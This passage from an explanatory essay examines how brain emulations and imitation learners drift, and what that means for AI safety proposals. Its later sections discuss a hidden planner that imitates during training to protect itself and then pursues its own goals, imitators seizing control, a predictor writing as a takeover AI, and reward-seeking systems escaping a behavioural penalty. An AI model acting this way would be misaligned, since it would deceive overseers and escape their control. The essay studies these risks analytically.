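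The method detects effects that recur over 100 or more trials, so this fading doesn't show that the brain absorbed the disturbance. If the added spikes made a neuron fire more a second later in half the trials and less in the other half, the average would show no effect, even if the spikes had changed the course of every trial. Detecting those changes would require a second run from the same state without the added spikes.

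### Chaos or noise in whole-brain recordings

An *electroencephalogram* (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the head, each of which picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons. Researchers disagree about whether the EEG of a healthy person shows chaos or noise.

Researchers often compare a recording with *surrogate data*, artificial recordings that keep some of its properties and randomise the rest. *Comparative study of nonlinear properties of EEG signals* (2009) shuffled recordings from healthy people, found that a measure of complexity changed little, and concluded that normal brain activity is random. But shuffling also destroys the ordinary rhythms of an EEG, so a measure that changes so little is probably too crude to detect chaos.

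*Research on the relation of EEG signal chaos characteristics* (2010) compared EEG recordings with surrogate data that kept their rhythms and found signs of a chaotic component, though its measure of determinism fluctuated widely. *Everything you wanted to ask about EEG* (2009) argues that such tests can show at most that a simple random process might have produced a recording, not that one did. *Surrogate Data Method Requires End-Matched Segmentation of Electroencephalographic Signals* (2018) still described it as an open question whether the EEG is chaotic. But according to AI Impacts, the EEG is plainly chaotic during epileptic seizures, and uncertainty about the brain's state then doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

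AI Impacts points out that chaos and noise both make a brain hard to predict. The difference matters for an emulation because its old errors fade if the brain is a stable system disturbed by noise, but grow if the brain is chaotic. An EEG may be a poor way to tell which is the case, because two brains could have similar rhythms while quite different neurons were firing.

### When two chaotic systems receive the same input

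Two chaotic systems can converge if the same outside signal drives both. The tent map with slope 2, running alone, doubles small gaps at every step. Now let an outside signal s, which varies between 0 and 2 as the map's own state does, supply 60 per cent of each new state:

new state = 0.4 × (tent map of the old state) + 0.6 × s.

Two runs with the same signal can differ only in the first part, so each step multiplies the gap between them by at most 0.4 × 2, or 0.8. Runs that start at 0.2 and 1.0 are less than 0.01 apart after 20 steps. An imitator with an error of 0.001 per step eventually stays within 0.005 of the original, however long the run. If both then lose the signal and follow the tent map alone, the gap can exceed 1 within eight steps.

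In this example, a weak signal doesn't stop small gaps from growing. If it supplies only 30 per cent of each new state, the gaps still grow by a factor of 1.4 per step.

The repeated current in Mainen and Sejnowski's experiments had a similar effect. *Transient Resetting* (2006) interprets their result as a sign that a shared fluctuating current can almost completely synchronise identical, unconnected neurons, even when they start in different states. *A Computational Study of Spike Time Reliability* (2013) connects the result with research on chaotic systems that synchronise under shared noise. In an essay in The Transmitter, the theorist Kanaka Rajan describes a related effect in whole circuits, which can reduce their own chaos when an animal attends to even subtle sensory input.

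Nolte and colleagues fed the same recorded whisker signals into separate runs of their model. Some neurons then fired at almost exactly the same times in every run, although the signals arrived through only 7 per cent of the connections onto neurons in one layer of the cortex and less than 3 per cent in another. The network itself passed on and strengthened the shared signal. But the runs converged only partly and briefly. Runs that started from identical states still separated as fast as before, though they did not end up as far apart.

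An emulation that reads the same letters and hears the same news as a person may therefore stay closer to that person than one that runs alone. The benefit shrinks as soon as the two act differently. If the emulation accepts an invitation that the person declines, they will meet different people and receive different replies. A shared environment helps most with events that neither can influence.

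### Matching the kind of behaviour

Sandberg and Bostrom expect a brain emulation to differ from the original because of noise or chaos, but to stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise or chaos. They note that even three connected neurons can be chaotic, so a strict definition of emulation, which requires the model's state to stay close to the brain's, probably rules out emulating a brain. They suggest a looser definition, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, making the result "practically indistinguishable from a possible evolution of the original system".

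Their success criteria include a looser standard for copying an individual, which requires the emulation's activity to resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's. An emulation of an unusual person could drift far from the original and still meet this standard, because no other brain would be a closer match.

The proposal also depends on *scale separation*, which means that above some level of detail only the averages of the smaller parts matter. A computer's logic works this way because small differences in voltage don't change a 0 into a 1. Turbulent flow lacks this separation, so predicting its large movements requires simulating the small ones.

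In a brain, the cut-off might be at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the detailed chemistry, or at chemical concentrations instead of single molecules. Most participants at a 2007 workshop thought an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if no suitable cut-off exists.

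AI Impacts explains that a non-chaotic scale could help even if larger scales are chaotic, because it would average out the random motion of molecules before that motion could affect the larger scales. If the exact course of brain activity matters, the evidence on extra spikes suggests that this averaging must happen at or below the level of the single neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. Averaging over groups of neurons might still be enough to preserve the same kind of behaviour.

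### Testing emulations by what they do

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, assume that emulation will succeed and ask how to measure its quality. They propose tests of the network, such as firing rates, intervals between spikes and responses to stimuli, and tests of behaviour, such as memory, planning, language and recall of events from the person's life. The emulation should match the person's results rather than score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. They call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient".

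They suggest testing immediately after the upload, before new experiences change the person. That would measure errors in the copy but miss drift, which they also have reason to worry about, since they warn that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it.

Later tests would need something to compare the emulation with, but the original brain would no longer be alive, because the usual plan for scanning it involves slicing it. One substitute would be to run the emulation twice from the same state and with the same inputs, using smaller time steps in one run. Linssen and Koene recommend comparing such variants to check the simulation method. If the test results diverged over simulated months, the time step would be affecting long-run behaviour. Agreement would not prove that the emulation was faithful, because both runs could share the same mistakes in the scan.

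No animal emulation is yet good enough for a test of this kind. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reviews the field as of about the start of 2026. A model of the fruit fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons uses the fly's actual wiring and reproduces aspects of feeding and grooming. But most of its neurons were silent during the feeding test, and the model doesn't fly, court or learn. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover only half of them for a few minutes.

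In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, for about five minutes of biological time. They had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse brain scan. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so the five minutes would have taken ten hours, and a month would take almost ten years. Schons lists the features that a true emulation needs, including wiring that changes with experience, and finds that no existing model has them all. None of these projects has measured how well an emulated animal's habits or memories hold up over weeks.

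### Would feedback suppress the errors?

Some people expect a sharp threshold in how accurate a brain emulation must be. They argue that errors in a crude emulation will compound so fast that it obviously fails within minutes, while the brain's own negative feedback will suppress the errors in a good enough one and keep it faithful indefinitely. They therefore think an emulation is unlikely to seem right at first and then drift slowly away.

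Brains do have a great deal of feedback. Several researchers quoted in The Transmitter stress that mechanisms ranging from single molecules to large networks push a brain back towards normal function. Most seizures stop by themselves within minutes. One of the researchers studies a small network of neurons in crustaceans that keeps working through temperature changes of more than 20 degrees Celsius.

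The same researcher says that many different settings of cells and circuits are "good enough", and that a circuit can shift among them without losing its function. This weakens the threshold argument, because feedback can keep a brain working while still letting it change. A brain that has lost a memory or become more suspicious may still have normal firing rates. Linssen and Koene note that missing connections in a scan could erase memories, and ordinary regulation has no record of the original connections.

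Feedback also can't correct an error in its own target. A thermostat set to 21 degrees instead of 20 will keep the room at 21. If an emulation gets the normal level of a stress hormone slightly wrong, feedback will keep returning the hormone to the wrong level.

Slow changes are the hardest case for Sandberg and Bostrom's softer definition. Suppose random noise moves some quantity in the brain by about 1 unit per step, and the emulation adds a constant error of 0.1 units per step. A short test would probably miss an error a tenth the size of the noise. The error's eventual effect depends on how strongly feedback pulls the quantity back.

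| Share of a disturbance that feedback removes per step | Typical spread due to noise | Shift due to the emulation's error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 1 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 22 | 100 |
| None (after 10,000 steps) | 100 | 1,000 |

With strong feedback, the shift is too small to distinguish from the noise. With weak feedback, it becomes several times larger than the noise, because random pushes partly cancel while a constant error accumulates. If a step is one minute, a quantity in the third row takes about half a day to recover halfway from a disturbance, as a mood might. The last row is closer to learning, where a change can be permanent. An emulation could therefore pass every test on its first afternoon and be a noticeably different person after a few weeks.

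We don't know how many of the brain's slow quantities are like this. Moods usually lift, and people relearn things they have forgotten, so even these quantities are subject to some feedback. But part of that feedback comes from friends, routines and the body, and an emulation would get that part only if someone supplied those things.

### What hyperbolicity would require

The shadowing lemma would apply to an emulation only if the brain were hyperbolic. The same limits on growth and shrinkage would have to hold for every small change in the brain's state, from a voltage to the strength of one synapse, whether the person was asleep, arguing or doing sums. A version of the lemma for brains would also have to allow for noise and outside input.

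Memory is one reason to doubt this. A change in a synapse that stores a memory for years neither grows nor fades much. If the change faded by a steady 0.1 per cent a day, the brain could still be hyperbolic in that direction, but a small error repeated every day would build up to a thousand times its size.

If sensory input can reduce chaos, the number of directions in which small errors grow may also change over time, which is the condition that made shadowing fail in coupled maps. *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* (2024) builds on evidence that the slow electrical activity of a conscious brain lies near the boundary between stability and chaos. At that boundary the largest Lyapunov exponent is zero, so a system of this kind can't be hyperbolic there.

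Nobody has been able to test directly how sensitive brains are to small errors. *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains* (2023) explains that this test would require measuring the starting state of the whole nervous system within a fraction of a millisecond. The 2024 paper says that researchers can calculate the degree of chaos with some certainty only in a simulation, where they control the noise and the starting state. That calculation describes the simulated brain, which may amplify or absorb errors differently from the real one.

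## Proposals to give long work to imitated people

Some AI safety researchers want to use imitated people for work that would take years. They worry that an AI system much more capable than people may pursue goals its makers did not intend. An accurate imitation of a trusted person would start with that person's goals, and its owners could copy it and speed it up as computers improve. Groups of these imitations might work out how to make other AI systems safe, or police the development of dangerous ones.

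These plans need runs far longer than a month of 2,880 decisions. An imitation running at 100 times normal speed simulates a century in one calendar year. At 2,880 decisions per simulated month, it makes about 3.5 million decisions in that year.

### Copying a household

Michael Cohen's early version of the idea was to imitate humans. A group of people lives in a house with a computer, which shows them images, videos and audio files and records what they type. Software searches a set of possible rules for the one that most probably produced the recordings, freezes it and runs many copies at high speed. Cohen hoped enough of these imitations could stop anyone from building an unsafe AI system.

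Cohen cited a mathematical result in support. If the set includes the household's true rule, then with enough data the most probable rule assigns nearly the right probability to every future event, however distant. The result would deal with drift because it covers whole runs instead of single steps. But it doesn't establish how much data is enough, and the set almost certainly won't contain a rule that describes the household exactly.

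In a later variant, the real people occasionally step in. They haven't experienced what the imitation has done, so they read a record of it, perhaps only the last hundred actions. Cohen accepted that a perfect imitation of people working this way would behave like someone with amnesia who relies on notes.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) turned the idea of consulting the real person into a method with proofs. Earlier theory assumed tasks that restart, as a racing game does. This method also covers work that can't restart, such as a sales representative's relationship with a client.

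The imitator keeps many models of the person and weights them by how well they explain the person's choices. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. If one leading model gives a 0.9 probability that the person would accept a request and another gives 0.6, the imitator accepts with probability 0.6 and refuses with probability 0.1. It asks the person with the remaining probability of 0.3.

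Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of the cubed chances of asking a question at each step has a finite expected value, even over an endless run. Questions therefore become rarer but may never stop. For example, a chance of 1/√t at step t would give about 106 questions in the month of 2,880 decisions and about 3,700 in the century.

In a simulated test, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. There were 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and about 12,300 steps in each run involved a request. The imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client left. The proof's guarantee is much weaker. If all 531,441 models of the agent start out equally likely, the proven limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway.

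Another theorem is that an event that is extremely unlikely with the person in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the true model stays among the leading ones. The guarantee weakens over time. The proven limit on how far the imitator's runs can differ from the person's, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, grows as t^(2/3), where t is the length of the run. The limit for a run ten times as long is about 4.6 times as large.

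One of the models must match the person exactly, which the researchers concede is often unrealistic. The theorems about how events unfold also require the person to answer as if they had taken every earlier action themselves. Someone asked about a client on day 400 may remember only the few days when the imitator consulted them, so they may answer differently than if they had dealt with that client for all 400 days.

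### Would a good imitator try to seize control?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer six arguments that a powerful imitator would be dangerous in itself. They also argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans with such control would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes towards good imitations.

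In several of the six arguments, a part of the imitator takes over for its own ends. According to one, good prediction requires choosing what to think about, such choices need a goal, and most goals are easier to reach with control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would only ever have seen its choices affect a short computation, so in the simplest model of its situation it would have no influence on the outside world.

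Another argument is that a network could contain a hidden planner that imitates well during training to protect itself and acts on its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that, during training, the planner would only have to approve the output of the part that simulates a human. Since this requires no computation, they argue, training would repurpose the planner's share of the network for something more useful.

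These replies concern an imitator that learns from recordings of people. They don't rule out gradual drift in an imitation with no hidden aims. They would also need to be reconsidered if the imitator kept learning while its outputs changed the data it received next.

The danger is greater if developers also train the imitator to earn rewards. They often try to constrain such a system by penalising it for departing from a model of trusted behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty is unreliable when the model has been trained to predict what a trusted person would do.

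Suppose the person would never take a certain action in some new situation, but the model is uncertain and assigns it a probability of 1 per cent. A system that always takes the action incurs a penalty of ln 100 (about 4.6), which a large enough reward can outweigh. With an exact model of the person, the penalty would be infinite. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues suggest replacing the model with the imitator that asks for help, but computing that imitator's behaviour is still intractable without approximations.

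### Uploading by imitation

Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, starts from brain emulation. In AI safety, one agent is *aligned* with another if it wants what the other wants. A faster copy of a person's mind would probably share most of the person's aims, which suggests that a more capable agent can be aligned with a less capable one. Wyeth defines two versions of this claim:

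- *Weak upload sufficiency*: an emulation would usually have some concern for the person it was copied from. If its own needs were met, it would protect the original, even if it became more powerful than everyone else.
- *Strong upload sufficiency*: near-perfect alignment is possible between the two, even to the point where the emulation acts only on what the original wanted before the upload.

Wyeth is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one roughly holds for some people but not others. Even a perfect copy can fail the strong test. If someone wants to keep living in their own house, their copy will want to live there too, so the two will be rivals from the start. An emulation can also pass the weak test while failing all four standards of fidelity. It might drop the original's projects and answer letters quite differently, yet still protect the original from harm.

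Wyeth proposes to learn the emulation from recordings, without waiting for brain scanning. Training would start from scratch instead of from a large language model, so the system would probably not begin much more capable than the person. The data would include measurements of the person's brain activity, which make the next action easier to predict. These measurements would be increasingly out of date as training went on, so the system could not simply detect a choice the person had already made.

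In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* (2025), Wyeth says that the model must keep acting as the person would in new circumstances and over long runs, and regards this as a hard but fairly familiar kind of engineering and theoretical problem.

### Drift after a single upload

Wyeth points out that an emulation made once would tend to drift away from the person it was copied from. It would have to keep studying that person just to understand their current goals. Wyeth suspects that strong upload sufficiency would usually decay into the weak kind, or into something worse.

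Some of this drift would happen even if the emulation were perfect, because it and the original would lead different lives. At 100 times normal speed, the emulation would have a century of experiences while the original had a year. The original couldn't supervise it closely either. Someone who spent all day reading the emulation's records, at the speed a person would have produced them, could follow only 1 per cent of its life.

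One remedy is to restart the emulation every month from a fresh copy of the original. But the emulation lives through more than eight years in each of those months, and the restart erases whatever it learned. Another is to run the same researcher for one day at a time, with written notes from all the earlier days but no memory of them. A day is too short for the researcher to drift, but the notes can still drift because a mistaken conclusion can pass from one day's notes to the next.

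### Imitating how a person learns

Notes may also be a poor substitute for learning. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that no set of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert. Current language models keep their *weights*, the numbers set by training, fixed while in use, so anything new has to fit into the context window. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) say in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers mostly treat continued learning as managing that context.

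Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate "Joe today" or Joe after a month of studying a known branch of mathematics. But Byrnes thinks it can't imitate how Joe learned during that month, at least not well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a new field. To do that, the model would have to use fixed weights to reproduce the effects of a different learning system whose weights change millions of times.

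Byrnes proposed a test in which a model is trained on text containing no linear algebra, given textbooks on the subject in its context window, and asked to go beyond them. Byrnes predicted that the model would fail, because each new word comes from a fixed number of processing steps and the ideas build on one another in a long chain. One commenter replied that the model could write down its partial understanding and build on that. Byrnes answered that the model would understand those notes no better than the textbooks. Nobody had run the test at the time.

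Adding a separate method of continued learning, an obvious response, would invalidate the safety argument. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then learns from the score alone, it will soon stop being kind.

Wyeth replied that imitation could remain the only objective. The system would learn during its run because people learn, and it would have been trained to change in the same way as the person. Byrnes then allowed, for the sake of argument, that one could search a family of learning methods for the one that matched a person. But Byrnes wrote that even ambitious searches like this have covered only about 100 bits of choices, far fewer than it takes to specify a learning method.

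Wyeth's answer saves the safety argument in principle, but it requires the imitator to copy the person's way of learning very accurately. Suppose each disappointment lowers a person's trust in colleagues by 1 per cent and the imitator's by 1.5 per cent. After one disappointment, the difference is too small to notice. After 100, the person has 37 per cent of their original trust left and the imitator has 22 per cent.

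An imitator that keeps changing also soon differs from the system its developers tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that developers usually freeze a model before they evaluate it.

### Predicting a researcher or simulating one

Some plans use a language model to predict the finished work directly, without simulating its author. For example, the model might predict an article that a safety researcher will publish in 2050. It then has to forecast both the researcher and the world in 2050. If it predicts that AI systems will have taken over by then, its best prediction may be an article written by one of those systems under the researcher's name.

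Suppose the model assigns that a 20 per cent chance. Suppose also that, by the model's estimate, a full solution to the safety problem would appear in half of the articles written by an AI but in only 1 per cent of those by the real researcher. If the user's prompt begins by announcing a full solution, the chance that an AI is the author rises to about 93 per cent, and the model will probably continue the article as an AI would.

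A simulation would instead place the researcher in a quiet office where no AI takes over, and let them work. Prompting can't guarantee this, because a prompt only specifies the text to continue, and the model still has to infer what kind of world produced it. Wyeth, who wants a simulation, considers a similar problem the biggest obstacle: the training data must include every outside influence on the person, so that the system only has to model the person.

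The two approaches also differ in how errors arise. Predicting a distant article in one step avoids simulating decades of work day by day, but takes the model far from its training data. Simulating the researcher day by day keeps each step close to that data for longer, but errors can compound.

Wyeth also discusses an argument by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that predicting a person is harder than being that person. A simulated person only has to make one choice, while a predictor has to work out how likely each possible choice is. Training for prediction might therefore produce something cleverer than the person, which plays them as an actress plays a part. Wyeth hopes that the brain measurements will make prediction easy enough for a plain simulation to do it.

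### People in conditions nobody has lived in

A faithful imitation would also copy the way a person goes wrong. Wyeth accepts that an upload might go insane if it ran 10,000 times faster than everything around it, and that torture could turn almost any emulation against its original. The effect of great power is also untested. Cohen and Hutter rely on the historical record, in which no human has ever controlled all of humanity. But no human has ever been able to, so we can't tell from that record how much people would hold back if they had the means.

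Commenters on Wyeth's post raised the problems of ruthless people and of owners who abuse emulations on private computers. In response, Wyeth proposes choosing the first uploads carefully and making more than ten of them, so that the decent ones can restrain the others. This protects against a few bad choices, but less well against a condition that affects every upload, such as isolation or extreme speed. The imitator that asks for help has the same weakness, because its theorem guarantees only that events that would have been unlikely with the real person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator.

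### Which version of the person to be faithful to

People's values change over decades, so an imitation whose values have changed after 20 years hasn't necessarily failed. We could compare its values with the person's current values or with those the person would have after the same 20 years, or we could ask whether the person would approve of the changes.

When a commenter objected that a fast copy would soon have different values, Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change. The commenter guessed that most of this endorsement is close to a tautology, since people judge the change by their current values. Asking the earlier self is more informative, but can still mislead if done one year at a time. Suppose a person would approve of a one-point shift on some scale but be horrified by a shift of 20. If their values moved one point a year in the same direction, each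 year's self would approve of the next, but the first would be horrified by the one 20 years later. These small shifts add up like the errors in the sum εH.

The second comparison, between the imitation and the person after the same number of years, requires someone who has lived that long. When Byrnes asked why Wyeth wouldn't run a million fast copies of one person, Wyeth answered that it may be hard to imitate anyone faithfully for 1,000 years. Nobody has lived that long, so it isn't clear what the right behaviour would be.

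A shadowing guarantee, if anyone could prove one for a human mind, would come closest to this second comparison. It would mean that someone almost exactly like the original at the start could have lived the imitation's life and ended up with its values. The original might still have turned out very differently, because small initial differences can grow. If differences faded instead, and both had the same experiences, the imitation would end up close to what the original would have become.

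Shadowing wouldn't hold the imitation to the person's present values, because the true orbit it follows can move away from them. It also wouldn't ensure the person's approval, since their possible futures may include some they would now find horrifying.

### Horizon, correction and new situations

Each plan depends on assumptions about how long the imitation runs, what the living person does to correct it, and how it behaves in situations the recordings don't cover.

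| Plan | Length of run | Correction by the living person | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's frozen household | Years, at high speed | None after freezing, except in the later variant | The frozen rule must already cover them |
| Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator | No limit | Answers questions, with full knowledge of the past | It asks if its leading models disagree |
| Wyeth's learned emulation | Long, with speed rising as computers improve | None built in once it is running | It must learn as the person would |
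| One day at a time, with notes | Any number of short runs | Can supply a fresh copy | The notes must explain them within a day |

The frozen household is the weakest proposal when judged by its own aims. It is supposed to deal with new threats for years, which will take it into situations its recordings don't cover, and by then nobody will be correcting it.

The imitator that asks for help handles new situations best, but it asks only when its leading models make different predictions. If they all make the same wrong prediction, it acts without asking. Running faster also makes the wait for a reply longer in the imitator's own time. At 100 times normal speed, a person's ten-minute delay becomes almost 17 hours.

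Wyeth expects to get several attempts, because an emulation that fails to generalise should also be unable to do great harm. Having several attempts helps with failures that people can recognise, but slow drift is harder to spot. If an emulation ran at 100 times normal speed, a tester could watch ten years of its life in about five weeks, but would have to wait ten years to see how the imitated person had changed.
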